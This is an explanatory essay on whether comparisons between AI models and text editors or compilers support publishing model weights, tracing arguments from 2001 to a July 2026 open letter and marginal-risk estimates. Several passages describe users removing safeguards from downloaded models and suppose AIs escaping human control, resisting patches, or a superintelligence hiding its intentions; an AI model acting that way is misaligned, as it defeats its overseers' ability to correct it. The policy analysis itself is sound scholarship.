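# Comparing AI Systems to General-Purpose Software Tools in Debates over Openness

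## What are editors, compilers and AI models, and what does comparing them have to prove?

A company that has trained an advanced AI model can keep it on its own computers and sell access, or it can publish the model for anyone to download. People debating that choice often compare AI models to general-purpose tools such as text editors, compilers and computers, whose makers do not fix what people use them for. Blackmailers have written letters on computers for decades, yet nobody proposes to restrict word processing, and some supporters of publication conclude that nobody should restrict AI models either. Their opponents reply that a model differs from an editor in ways that matter. Judging between them requires knowing roughly what these things are and when a comparison proves anything.

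### Editors, compilers and source code

A text editor is a program for writing and changing plain text, meaning characters without fonts or page layout. Examples include Notepad, which comes with Windows, and Vim and Emacs, which many programmers use. The editor displays the characters the user types and writes them to a file when the user saves. Some editors colour the keywords of a programming language or complete a half-typed name, but the content comes from the user.

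Programmers use editors to write source code, the human-readable text of a program. A processor runs only machine code, sequences of numbers that stand for very small operations, such as adding two values or fetching one from memory. A compiler translates source code into machine code. It checks the text against the grammar of the programming language, works out which operations the text calls for, and writes a file of equivalent machine instructions, called the compiled program or "binary". A compiler does more than an editor, since its output looks nothing like what the programmer typed, but the programmer's text still determines what the finished program will do. A compiler translates a virus in the same way as a payroll system.

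Anyone can run a binary without seeing the source code, and much commercial software ships without it. Fixing a bug is harder without the source code, because a programmer must work backwards from the machine instructions instead of editing the faulty line and recompiling. For this reason, the GNU Project's *What is Free Software?*, a founding document of the free software movement, defines source code as "the preferred form of the program for making changes in".

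### What "open source" permits

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, use for any purpose, change and share. The idea grew out of the free software movement of the 1980s, where "free" meant liberty, not price. Developers around the Netscape browser and the Linux operating system coined the term "open source" in the late 1990s (Young, 2026, *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?*). The GNU Project regards the two philosophies as different but accepts that nearly all open-source programs are also free software.

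Under the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), an open source licence must let people distribute modified versions and must not exclude any person, group or field of use, such as business or genetic research. It may include a warning about a country's export restrictions but may not make compliance with them a condition. An author who publishes under such a licence therefore permits even uses they detest.

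That permission has limits, which the comparison with AI tends to leave out. In *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* (2012), the GNU Project's founder, Richard Stallman, pointed out that a free program's licence doesn't protect people from prosecution if they use the program to commit fraud. Authors also don't have to build every feature that users might want. The GNU Project even counts a program as free when it arbitrarily rejects some inputs, because users can delete the code responsible and share the result. Similarly, a developer may train refusals into a downloadable AI model, and whoever downloads the model may try to remove them.

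### Models and weights

Developers train a modern AI model on examples rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher and advocate of open release, describes the procedure for language models in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024). The developer starts with random numbers and passes in a stretch of text that has been converted to numbers. The computer multiplies and adds the two sets to produce a guess at the next word. The training program compares the guess with the actual next word, then adjusts the model's numbers slightly so that the guess would be closer. It repeats this an enormous number of times.

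The weights are the numbers that remain at the end of training, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. Howard prints the first five weights of Meta's Llama 3 70B, which are 0.0005, 0.0005, 0.0004, 0.0012 and −0.0016. The code that runs the model is under 300 lines. Nearly everything that makes the model useful is therefore in the weights, which no person wrote. This is why people dispute whether weights are more like source code or a binary.

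Training from scratch is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars, with the main stage of training taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, is far cheaper because it starts from finished weights. One of Howard's examples shows how much fine-tuning can change a model's answers. Alibaba's Qwen 2 72B generated answers that Taiwan had never been a country and that the detention camps in Xinjiang were a lie. Other developers fine-tuned the model in about 0.03% of the original training time. The new version's answers described Taiwan as a sovereign state whose status is disputed and gave an estimate of a million or more people in the camps.

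Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that developers use to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Filters and monitoring usually run on the developer's computers, separately from the model, so a downloaded copy does not include them.

A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private and lets others use the model only through a service. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) reserves the name "Open Source AI" for models that come with the weights, the training code, and either the training data or a detailed account of it. Olmo, from the research institute Ai2, meets this definition, but widely used open-weight models such as DeepSeek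 and Qwen do not. Meta published the weights of its first LLaMA model in 2023 under a licence that prohibited commercial reuse, and by Young's account the Initiative refused to call the model open source for that reason.

*Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, treats openness as a spectrum from fully closed to fully open, since a developer can publish or withhold each component separately. The label "open source" may therefore guarantee much less for a model than for an editor. The best open models are nonetheless capable. According to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), the UK government's AI institute put them only four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities.

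### Release and deployment

A file of weights does nothing until someone runs it. Release means publishing the weights, while deployment means using a model in a product or service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. A system's operator runs it and decides who may use it and what it may access. An operator who connects a model to a browser, a memory and other software can turn it into an agent, an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and taking actions.

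Howard wants lawmakers to regulate deployment but not release, because a list of numbers harms nobody by itself. The premise is true, but it is equally true of a computer virus on a disk that nobody has opened. Release changes who can operate the model. The developer of a closed model can cut off a customer or withdraw the service, but once the weights are released, anyone with suitable hardware can deploy the model and the developer cannot recall it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "release" more broadly, to include access to a model whose weights stay private. In the dispute over openness, the word should mean only publishing the weights, because only that is irreversible.

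### How an argument from analogy works

An argument from analogy applies a conclusion about a familiar case to a new one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the form: *S* is similar to *T* in certain known respects; *S* has some further feature *Q*; therefore *T* has *Q* too, or something like it. The conclusion does not follow with certainty. Good and bad arguments both fit this form, and philosophers have found no general rule for telling them apart.

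An editor and an AI model are both software, both come as downloads and both run on ordinary processors, but these similarities don't establish anything about blame. Listing ways in which the two look different doesn't help a critic much either. The psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines analogy as the same system of relations holding across different sets of things, whether or not the things themselves are alike. A model could therefore look nothing like an editor and still stand in the same relation to its maker, its user and the user's victim.

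Matching relations is not enough either, because a closer match can make a weaker argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the argument that microbes may live on Mars because they live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Mars today is frozen, so it matches Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But ancient Mars was the better candidate for life, because cold makes life less likely.

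The philosopher Paul Bartha offers a more useful test, which the encyclopedia sets out as two conditions. In the familiar case there must be a clear connection between the shared features and the verdict. And there must be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the new case, with no critical disanalogy, that is, no difference that breaks it. (A disanalogy in general is a difference between two compared things that weakens a conclusion drawn from their likeness.)

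British courts decided whether a 1932 verdict applied to new cases by checking whether the reasons behind it were present again. In that verdict, the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The maker could have foreseen that carelessness would hurt someone, and the consumer had no chance to examine the contents. A later court applied the principle to engineers whose negligent repair caused a lift to fall. But a workman hurt by a defective crane could not rely on the principle, even though a crane is much more like a lift than a bottle of ginger beer is, because he had had the opportunity to examine the crane and knew of its defects.

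Advocates of an analogy tend to list similarities and critics to list differences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes. Neither list is therefore a fair sample. One partial remedy is to work out why the verdict on the familiar case holds before looking at the new one.

### The blackmail letter

Suppose that someone types a blackmail letter in a text editor, prints it and posts it. Put in full, the argument from that letter to AI runs as follows:

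1. People blame the blackmailer. They do not blame the editor's maker, and they do not want anyone to restrict the editor.
2. They judge this way because the editor has certain features.
3. An AI model has the same features.
4. No other difference between the editor and the model bears on the judgement.
5. Therefore, when someone does harm with an AI model, people should blame that person, and should neither blame the model's maker nor restrict the model.

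Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. People disagree about premises 3 and 4, but they cannot assess either without first spelling out premise 2, which debaters usually leave unstated.

Stallman's essay makes a closely related argument. He says that people may use a pen to write horrible things, even an order to torture a dissident, but the pen's maker must still have no power over what they write. He says the same of a text editor, a compiler or a kernel (the core of an operating system). His conclusion is narrower than step 5 because it concerns only the conditions that makers put in licences. It rests on a view about power over users and on the practical worry that thousands of conflicting conditions would make software unusable. Someone could accept his whole argument and still ask whether a state should restrict some product, or whether its maker should have published it.

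The reasons behind premise 1 come into view if one alters the editor a feature at a time and sees whether the verdict holds.

An ordinary text editor adds little to a blackmailer's abilities, because he could write the threat with a pen. If an editor could search the victim's email, find the damaging secret and draft the threat, people who could never have managed blackmail could attempt it, and the maker's innocence would be less obvious. In debates over AI, "marginal risk" means the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools.

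An editor also behaves predictably. The same key always produces the same letter, so both the maker and the buyer know what the product will do. An editor that started inserting threats into users' text after a harmless change of font would be a different sort of product, because its behaviour would be volatile. Volatility is how much, and how unpredictably, a system's behaviour shifts with small changes in its input, setting or training.

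An editor also does not act by itself. The person using it chose the victim, wrote the letter and posted it, and could have stopped at any point. If the user had typed only "get me some money", and the program had picked a target and sent the letter, fewer human decisions would come between the maker's product and the harm.

The editor stays the same after its maker finishes it, unless someone deliberately changes it, so whatever the maker established about its safety on the day of sale remains true a year later. The same would not be true of a program that rewrote itself overnight into a more capable one. In the AI debate, self-improvement means a system's contribution to making itself, or its successor, more capable.

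Finally, outsiders can find a fault in an open-source editor's code, correct it and share the correction. This reason fits the blackmail case less well than the others, because people excuse the maker of a closed editor just as readily, and no repair would stop anyone from typing a threat. Being able to inspect and repair the code matters more for accidents and security holes, and for the claim that publishing software makes it safer.

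Each of these five reasons is a separate test for AI. A model can pass some and fail others, and the results may differ between a closed model and an open-weight one, or between a chat service and an agent. The meaning of a mixed result depends on how the reasons combine. We can write the verdict as a function of the five features, $V = F(P_1, \ldots, P_5)$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such a formula a determination rule and illustrates it with used cars. If age, make, mileage and a few other factors fix a car's price, two cars that agree on all of them must have the same price. Likewise, if the five features fix the verdict, a model that matched the editor on all five would have to get the same verdict as the editor.

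Where the features differ, the formula gives no answer until someone specifies how $F$ weighs them. One person may think a tool that adds almost nothing deserves the excuse however erratic it is, while another may think a tool that acts by itself loses the excuse however little it adds. The list may also be incomplete, and the encyclopedia warns that establishing such a rule can be as hard as justifying the original analogy. Each test a model fails removes one reason for treating it like an editor. If it failed all five, the editor would be the wrong precedent, but anyone who wanted to restrict the model would still have to argue for that on other grounds.

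## Who has compared AI to ordinary software, and what did they argue for?

People have compared AI to ordinary software for at least 25 years, and the blackmail letter is only one of the ways they have done it. Four arguments share the comparison:

1. The blame argument: the maker of a general-purpose tool is not responsible for what other people do with it.
2. The safety argument: when more people can examine and improve a system, they find its faults sooner and defend themselves better against its misuse.
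3. The futility argument: nobody can stop the technology from spreading, so restrictions only hold back the people who obey them.
4. The access argument: wide availability spreads the benefits of a technology and keeps a few companies or governments from monopolising its power.

The blame argument rests on comparing a model to a tool, such as a text editor, and the safety argument on comparing it to a project, such as Linux, whose contributors read and correct one another's code. A blackmailer could use a model just as they would use a text editor, even if programmers could not look for faults in the model the way they do in Linux. The futility argument depends only on AI being easy to copy and hard to police, which is why people have also made it about encryption software. The access argument depends on whether people would do more good than harm with what they received.

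Stallman's remarks about pens and editors support the blame argument. Howard, the AI researcher Andrew Ng, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, and Dries Buytaert, who founded the Drupal software project, have made similar arguments about AI. But the blame argument is a small part of the comparison's longer history, which begins with a question about how to organise a project.

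### Early proposals for open-source AI

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a research group that wanted to build a generally intelligent machine. Someone on a mailing list asked why it had no project on SourceForge, a site for collaborating on open-source code. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), in *question for the singularity institute people*, replied that the institute might open-source some of its tools but not the AI. He had once planned to open-source the AI too, but changed his mind after reading Eric S. Raymond, a programmer who wrote about how open-source projects succeed. Yudkowsky wrote that open source works best when developers already understand what they are building, as with Linux, which was not the first system of its kind. He added that a project needs running code that does something impressive before volunteers will join, and a general AI might need a great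 deal of work before it did anything. He also argued that open-source contributors work in loose coordination, while an AI would probably need a very tightly knit team.

Yudkowsky did not mention danger, although the correspondent had asked whether outside help could damage the institute's mission. His reasons also concern building a system in public rather than publishing a finished one. A company that trains a model with its own staff and then posts the weights avoids all three problems. Someone could therefore agree with everything in his message and still favour releasing weights.

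Bill Hibbard's 2008 paper *Open Source AI* made the safety and access arguments together. He reasoned that if nobody can prove that an AI will stay friendly to humans as it changes, the next best thing is for as many intelligent people as possible to search its design for flaws. Even a proof would need to be published, because that is how mathematicians find errors in proofs. Hibbard also thought that the designers of a superhuman AI would be acting on behalf of all humanity, whether they liked it or not, and would be tempted to serve themselves because so much was at stake. He wanted the design to be public because people guard against corruption in their agents by insisting on seeing what the agents do.

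Hibbard's evidence came from his own software, Vis5D, which he released in 1989 and describes as the first open-source system for 3-D visualisation. None of the problems he had feared occurred. Users were generous and helpful, and the mailing lists never had a flame war, while mistrust plagued the community around a proprietary system in his own department. Hibbard admits that this is anecdotal. A more serious weakness is that visualisation software is of little use to a malicious person, so Vis5D's history would have been just as peaceful if openness did nothing to restrain misuse.

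Hibbard wrote that competent, well-meaning people should outcompete malicious builders of AI, and that good AIs should prevent bad ones. This plan needs time, which he expected to have because he thought that progress would be gradual up to human level and that years or even decades might then pass before an explosive increase in intelligence.

He also anticipated the comparison to weapons that critics of openness would later prefer. He conceded that humanity has arguably gained from keeping the details of nuclear and biological weapons secret, but in his view secrecy is more dangerous for AI. Those weapons are only good for harming people, and an elite that used them would destroy productive capacity and lose its legitimacy, so it has reasons to hold back. An elite that used AI selfishly would instead become richer and more powerful.

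Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, used Linux as their example of open development. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities roughly as broad as a person's.) They were building an open-source AGI framework, OpenCog, and hoped it would benefit from Linus's law, Raymond's maxim named after the creator of Linux: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." They distrusted self-appointed elites, and pointed out that a secret project could still fall into the wrong hands if outsiders seized it, its leaders became corrupt or a member defected.

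Goertzel and Pitt called their preference for openness intuitive and said that no one could rigorously weigh its benefits against the risk of terrorists adapting the code. They observed that terrorist groups make little use of the dangerous knowledge that is already public, apparently because the people who join them seldom have the skill to turn it into working technology. This is less reassuring when the thing published is a capable model, because a model, unlike a textbook, can do part of the engineering.

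The same paper argues in detail that a ban on dangerous AI research would fail. It predicts that once someone had built an AI that made human-level machines look imminent, some countries would press ahead whatever others decided. A forbidden AI project would be hard to detect, unlike a nuclear test, which inspectors can detect from abroad. If some countries broke the ban, the work could shift to governments that cared less about safety. A ban imposed before such an AI existed would also fail, because nobody could draw a clear line between dangerous research and work on ordinary search engines or trading programs.

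Goertzel and Pitt wrote this before training a leading model required vast numbers of specialised chips, which governments can monitor and restrict. The futility argument is therefore weaker for training a new frontier model than for copying weights that someone has already published.

### OpenAI and its critics

In May 2015, Sam Altman told Elon Musk in a message that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). If so, he thought, someone other than Google should develop it first, through an organisation that would make the technology belong to the world. That December they announced OpenAI, a non-profit. Its founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", as quoted in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015). The version of the announcement on OpenAI's website (2015) lacks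 the word "safely".

The journalist Steven Levy asked the pair whether they would be empowering a "Dr. Evil" who used their work. Altman could have used the blame argument, but he answered instead that most people are good, and that many AIs in many hands would restrain the occasional bad actor. He thought a single AI vastly more powerful than the others would be worse, because nothing could counteract it. He thus defended broad access on safety grounds, with protection coming from the spread of power rather than from readers finding bugs.

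Scott Alexander replied within a week in *Should AI Be Open?*, on his blog Slate Star Codex. He complained that Levy, Altman and Musk were all discussing who would "use" a superintelligence "as if it were a microwave". He argued that people can use only what they can control, and he doubted that anyone would control the first AI much cleverer than humans. Programs rarely do what their authors intend the first time, he wrote, and Google Maps still occasionally directed people over cliffs after years of work by excellent engineers. Google could quietly patch the map, but a more powerful AI might resist a patch.

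Alexander thought the important contest was between a careful developer, "Dr. Good", and a hasty one, "Dr. Amoral". If Dr. Good works out how to build a superintelligence and publishes the method while he tests it, Dr. Amoral can skip the tests and switch one on. In his view, openness therefore lets the least careful person in the world decide how soon a superintelligence is switched on. This matters most if AI could go from modest to superhuman ability very quickly, as Alexander feared.

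Alexander then compared AI to Windows himself. People had once worried that Microsoft would use its control of Windows to take over the internet, but Apple and Google outcompeted it, and anyone who disliked Windows could install Linux. He had complained that others treat AI like a microwave, and he applied his own comparison only to the case where AI advances slowly and stays controllable. In that case, he argued, society can cope with a dominant company. If AI advances fast, nobody will control it, and handing out copies will not help. He concluded that openness would gain little in the slow case and could be disastrous in the fast one. His argument is weakest in the slow case, because a company that monopolised a technology able to do most people's jobs could have far more power than Microsoft ever did. Hibbard had worried about this kind of power.

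Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's competing AI lab DeepMind, sent Alexander's essay to Musk on 2 January 2016. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange from the court record of Musk's lawsuit against Altman. The OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever accepted much of the essay's reasoning. He wrote that it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI. He took "open" to mean that everyone should benefit from the finished AI, which did not oblige OpenAI to share the science. He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short term "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published part of the exchange to show that Musk had never understood the mission as a promise to open-source AGI.

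The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, pointed out that a laboratory can separately choose to be open about its science, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities or goals, and that these choices have different effects. He thought that sharing safety techniques was clearly good as long as it did not reveal too much else. Sharing algorithms and code worried him because it would narrow the gap between competitors. If a finished AI needed six more months of work to make it controllable, a developer with a long lead could take that time, but one whose rivals had the same code would lose first place by pausing. The same pressure would discourage any safety measure that makes an AI slower.

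Bostrom also examined the idea that many AIs would keep one another in check. He agreed that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits. But he argued that several AIs might all escape human control, and that developers who share code are more likely to produce AIs with the same flaw. He remarked that the existence of many competing modern humans did little to protect the other human species that once lived alongside them.

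Bostrom's case for outside scrutiny is more careful than Linus's law. Outsiders who can study a system can make it more powerful as well as safer, so their involvement might just speed up progress on both. Bostrom expects safety to gain more because developers get plenty of objective feedback on whether their AI works but much less on whether it is safe. This makes it easier for them to fool themselves about safety, so they need critics more there.

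Another of Bostrom's points counts against Sutskever's plan to start open and close later. A developer who remains free to close has not credibly promised to share advanced AI, and that promise was one of the main reasons for being open. Early openness may still do little harm, since the information would probably have spread anyway by the time AI became dangerous.

Bostrom did not list trained weights as a separate kind of openness, and training a leading model was less expensive when he and Alexander first wrote on the subject. In August 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander explained that his original objection had assumed AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, allowing anyone who obtained them to become a leading laboratory. Someone who downloads an open-weight model today can use it but, in his view, cannot improve on it. This slightly overstates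 the difference, because people do fine-tune downloaded models, but fine-tuning falls far short of training the next frontier system. The 2015 warnings about Dr. Amoral therefore apply more strongly to publishing research and code than to publishing weights.

### Lessig's objection

Lawrence Lessig founded Creative Commons, which writes licences for sharing creative work, and sat on the board of the Free Software Foundation. In *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, a Transformer interview from the period after Meta released Llama 3, he nevertheless called the comparison with earlier software "obviously fallacious". He said that believing in GNU/Linux does not commit anyone to opening every risk to the world. He argued that nobody tried to prevent nuclear war by giving every country a bomb, and compared an open-weight model to a bomb that its maker gives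 away with no sure way to defuse it.

The bomb is a poor analogy for AI by the standard that Lessig applies to Linux. Hibbard's old reply that a bomb has no peaceful use still holds, and Lessig himself thinks that open models may be the only way for AI to reach the developing world. His case is stronger without the analogy. There is reason to doubt that AI will repeat the security record of open-source software, because computer scientists do not know how to control AI systems reliably and users can easily remove the safeguards from a downloaded model.

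Lessig also limits his own objection. He thought the models of the time were unlikely to pose a significant risk, but he worried about future ones. He said "maybe you wouldn't worry" if chips had kill switches for dangerous models, users could not strip out safeguards, and researchers understood control better. He rejects the safety argument for now but accepts much of the access argument.

### The July 2026 letter

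The dispute became much more political in mid-July 2026, when the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. White House officials accused Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. According to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, summarising *New York Times* reporting, officials considered sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. On 22 July, 179 start-ups wrote to the administration opposing such measures. They argued that cutting them off from foreign models would "function as a tax on intelligence", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump under pressure from all sides*.

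A larger group issued an open letter two days later. The original version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and two institutions of the open-source movement, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, when Willison (2026) described it in *Open letters about AI development*. Microsoft's later copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists Google, Amazon and OpenAI among the signatories, but Anthropic did not sign.

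The signatories begin with the open-source pioneers of the 1980s, who challenged the belief that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code. The results, they write, now support most of the internet and much of the US government's work. They say America "now faces a similar choice" with AI. Most of the rest is the access argument, that open weights let universities and small firms build on advanced models without training their own, keep prices down, and save customers from dependence on one supplier. The signatories also briefly make the futility argument, warning that premature restrictions could drive innovation overseas.

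The signatories again compare AI to software when they discuss safety. They argue that open-source software showed that transparency can be more secure than obscurity, so AI safety "may depend on" letting more people test and strengthen models. Closed models, they say, can also fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and reliance on a few of them creates single points of failure. They add that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'.

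They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of a model after release and cannot easily trace or reverse modified versions. Closed models don't carry these risks, but open-source software does, since its developers cannot recall it either. If irreversibility matters more for AI, it must be because a released model can do more damage or because its faults are harder to repair.

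Nvidia came closer to the blame argument three days later, when it launched an alliance for open AI security tools. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) quotes the company's statement that open models, "like any powerful technology, can be misused", and that the risks are not unique to open systems. This shows that closed models need precautions too, but not that open and closed models are equally risky.

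### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered on 27 July in a statement that Anthropic published. He said the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He also said that banning American businesses from using Chinese ones would be useless against misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI, whether or not it published the weights. He wanted to keep advanced chips out of China, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

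Amodei accepted most of the access argument, agreeing that open weights widen access, help competition in at least some uses and give customers more control. He rejected the safety argument as the letter's signatories put it. He thought it at least as likely that open weights would make safeguards harder to develop and would help attackers more than defenders. He feared that a capable model might help someone quickly weaponise a pandemic virus with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He wanted models tested before release to settle such questions.

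Amodei used the word "necessarily" to describe the signatories' claims about safeguards and defence, but they did not use it themselves. Their general conclusion was that openness "may" be among the most important paths to safety. They stated without qualification, however, that open weights let a broad community find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards, and that open models broaden defensive capability. They did not claim that defenders would gain more than attackers, which is harder to support when both can download the same model.

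Amodei's own position also has a gap. Anthropic's statement calls open-weight models a public good if they lack dangerous capabilities, but does not say what should happen to a model that fails its tests. Alexander noted in Astral Codex Ten that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If developers could not publish the weights of a model that failed, Amodei's policy might keep the most capable open models off the market without banning the category.

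Amodei also answered the futility argument. He argued that export controls can limit what China trains because it makes few advanced chips. But he admitted that testing would have to be global to be effective and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part. He thought it might, because biological attacks threaten China too.

### Money on both sides

Most parties to this dispute stood to gain from winning it. Bostrom had explained in 2016 that a software firm can give its program away and earn money from the consulting that users then need. Nvidia benefits from free models in the same way, as Shepard noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (2026), because wider adoption of AI means more chip sales. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, and both were preparing to go public when Kimi K3 appeared as a cheaper alternative.

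David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. A source close to the administration told Axios that leading labs or their allies proposed a ban on open models every three to five months (*The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, 2026). Amodei denied any such motive. According to reporting summarised by The Decoder, OpenAI and Anthropic have pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. This is compatible with Amodei's denial that he seeks a ban, because the chip controls and distillation measures he openly supports would also hold those rivals back.

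Google and OpenAI signed the letter although they sell mostly closed models, so commercial interest does not predict every signature. Such an interest does not make an argument false, but it is a reason to look for evidence that neither side selected. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the administration eventually drew back, and the framework it adopted for advanced models states that nothing in it restricts open models after release.

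### Alexander in 2026

By August 2026 Alexander had become neutral. In Astral Codex Ten he likened open weights to open-source software and took the access argument seriously. He wrote that an open model is the only kind a user can truly own, and that if AI becomes central to the economy, such ownership might decide whether people live as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". He also reported the popular form of the futility argument, that "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". But he expected open weights to prove unsustainable, since anyone can retrain a downloaded model to hack.

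His reasons for not opposing them were mainly political. He argued that voters and governments resist preparing for a disaster but react strongly after the first small one, so campaigners should use their influence to push for preventive action only where waiting would be fatal. He thought this was true of a hostile superintelligence, which would hide its intentions until it was ready, but not of criminal hacking, because billions of dollars of damage would lead governments to act well before the internet collapsed. Even with superintelligence, he thought the roughly six-month lead of closed models would give their developers some time to prepare, if they had learned to make their own models safe.

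Biological attacks were harder to fit into this scheme. Alexander pointed out that the median death toll of the non-state attacks in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents is zero, and that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He expected an early, small attack to provoke a ban. He acknowledged that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that none might happen between those two points.

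A government that waits until after the first attack to ban open weights cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded, so the model that helped the first attacker would still be available to the next. Waiting is safe only if the models people have downloaded by then add fairly little to what an attacker could do without them.

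## How much does the tool itself add to what an attacker or a defender can do?

A tool adds most when it supplies something its user lacks. Someone who writes a computer virus with a text editor and a compiler must already know how to write one. A capable model can propose a plan, write the code, explain why it failed and fix it, so its user may need to know little beyond the result they want.

People had other sources of skill before AI, however. A search engine finds tutorials, a textbook explains the theory, and a criminal with money can hire a programmer. In the comments under *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, an online essay about bioweapons and open models, one reader objected that the internet also helps bioterrorists communicate and learn. This is a good answer to anyone who would restrict a product merely because people can learn dangerous things from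 it, but it doesn't show that a model adds no more than a library does.

Readers of a textbook must work out which pages apply to their own problem, while a model responds to the user's own half-finished attempt. A hired expert can do that too, but experts charge, often refuse criminal work and sometimes report it to the police. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer gets this kind of help as privately as if they were reading a textbook. How much that adds to what they can do depends on how good the help is and what they could have got elsewhere.

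### Marginal risk in six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way of assessing the marginal risk of a release. They borrowed from the way computer security specialists analyse threats:

1. Identify the threat: who might misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm people already suffer without open-weight models.
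3. Establish how well existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal law, cope with it.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the harm, given those defences.
5. Estimate how easily defenders could adapt to whatever is new, perhaps with AI of their own.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The baseline in step 2 can be ordinary software, so the framework can be used to test the comparison with general-purpose tools. One of the paper's two worked cases is fake sexual images of real people. Abusers had long made these with the image editor Photoshop, which nobody proposes to ban, but Photoshop takes skill. Once somebody has fine-tuned an image model to depict a particular person, anyone can use it. Many such models run on a phone or laptop, and users can easily get around their safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk here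 and that good defences were hard to find.

They reached the opposite conclusion in their other case, automated searching for software flaws, where they judged the marginal risk low. They knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open-weight model, attackers already had free tools for the job, and defenders could use the same tools. Their judgment assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. They wrote in early 2024, and the models have since become far better at finding flaws.

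Kapoor and colleagues also applied the six steps to seven earlier analyses of misuse and found six incomplete, though they added that an incomplete analysis may still be correct. They did not offer the framework as a rule for deciding what to release, because it does not weigh the benefits of openness against the risks and cannot cover unforeseen dangers.

### A worked example

If a tool does not change how many people attempt a crime, the harm it adds in a year is

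$$\Delta H = N \times (p_1 - p_0) \times h$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts, $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the chances of success without and with the tool, and $h$ is the average harm of a success. Suppose that 1,000 fraudsters a year send false invoices to small firms, that one in ten succeeds, and that each success costs the victim £5,000. All the numbers here are invented.

| Tool | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Added harm a year |
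|---|---|---|---|
| Pen and paper (the baseline) | 1,000 | 10% | none |
| Text editor | 1,000 | 10.1% | £5,000 |
| Capable model, same fraudsters | 1,000 | 30% | £1,000,000 |
| Capable model, newcomers join in | 3,000 | 30% | £4,000,000 |

The editor makes the invoices slightly neater, while the model makes them convincing. In the last row, the model also attracts people who could not have written a plausible invoice before. With these newcomers, the formula becomes $\Delta H = (N_1 p_1 - N_0 p_0) \times h$, where $N_0$ and $N_1$ are the numbers of attempts before and after. A researcher who tested the model only with existing fraudsters would miss three quarters of the added harm.

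A tiny change in the chance of success can matter more than a large one if the harm is great enough. Suppose two groups a year attempt a biological attack that would kill ten million people, and a model raises each group's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.11%. The model then adds an expected $2 \times 0.001 \times 10{,}000{,}000 = 20{,}000$ deaths a year, although almost every year would pass without a successful attack. We could therefore learn very little about this kind of risk from a few years without one.

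The essay on open-weight models and bioweapons offers a guess that releasing models able to give amateurs significant help with bioweapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. The guess starts from the roughly 30 million deaths the essay attributes to COVID-19 and assumes that such models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of exactly 0.1% would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires an increase of about 0.3% or a deadlier disease.

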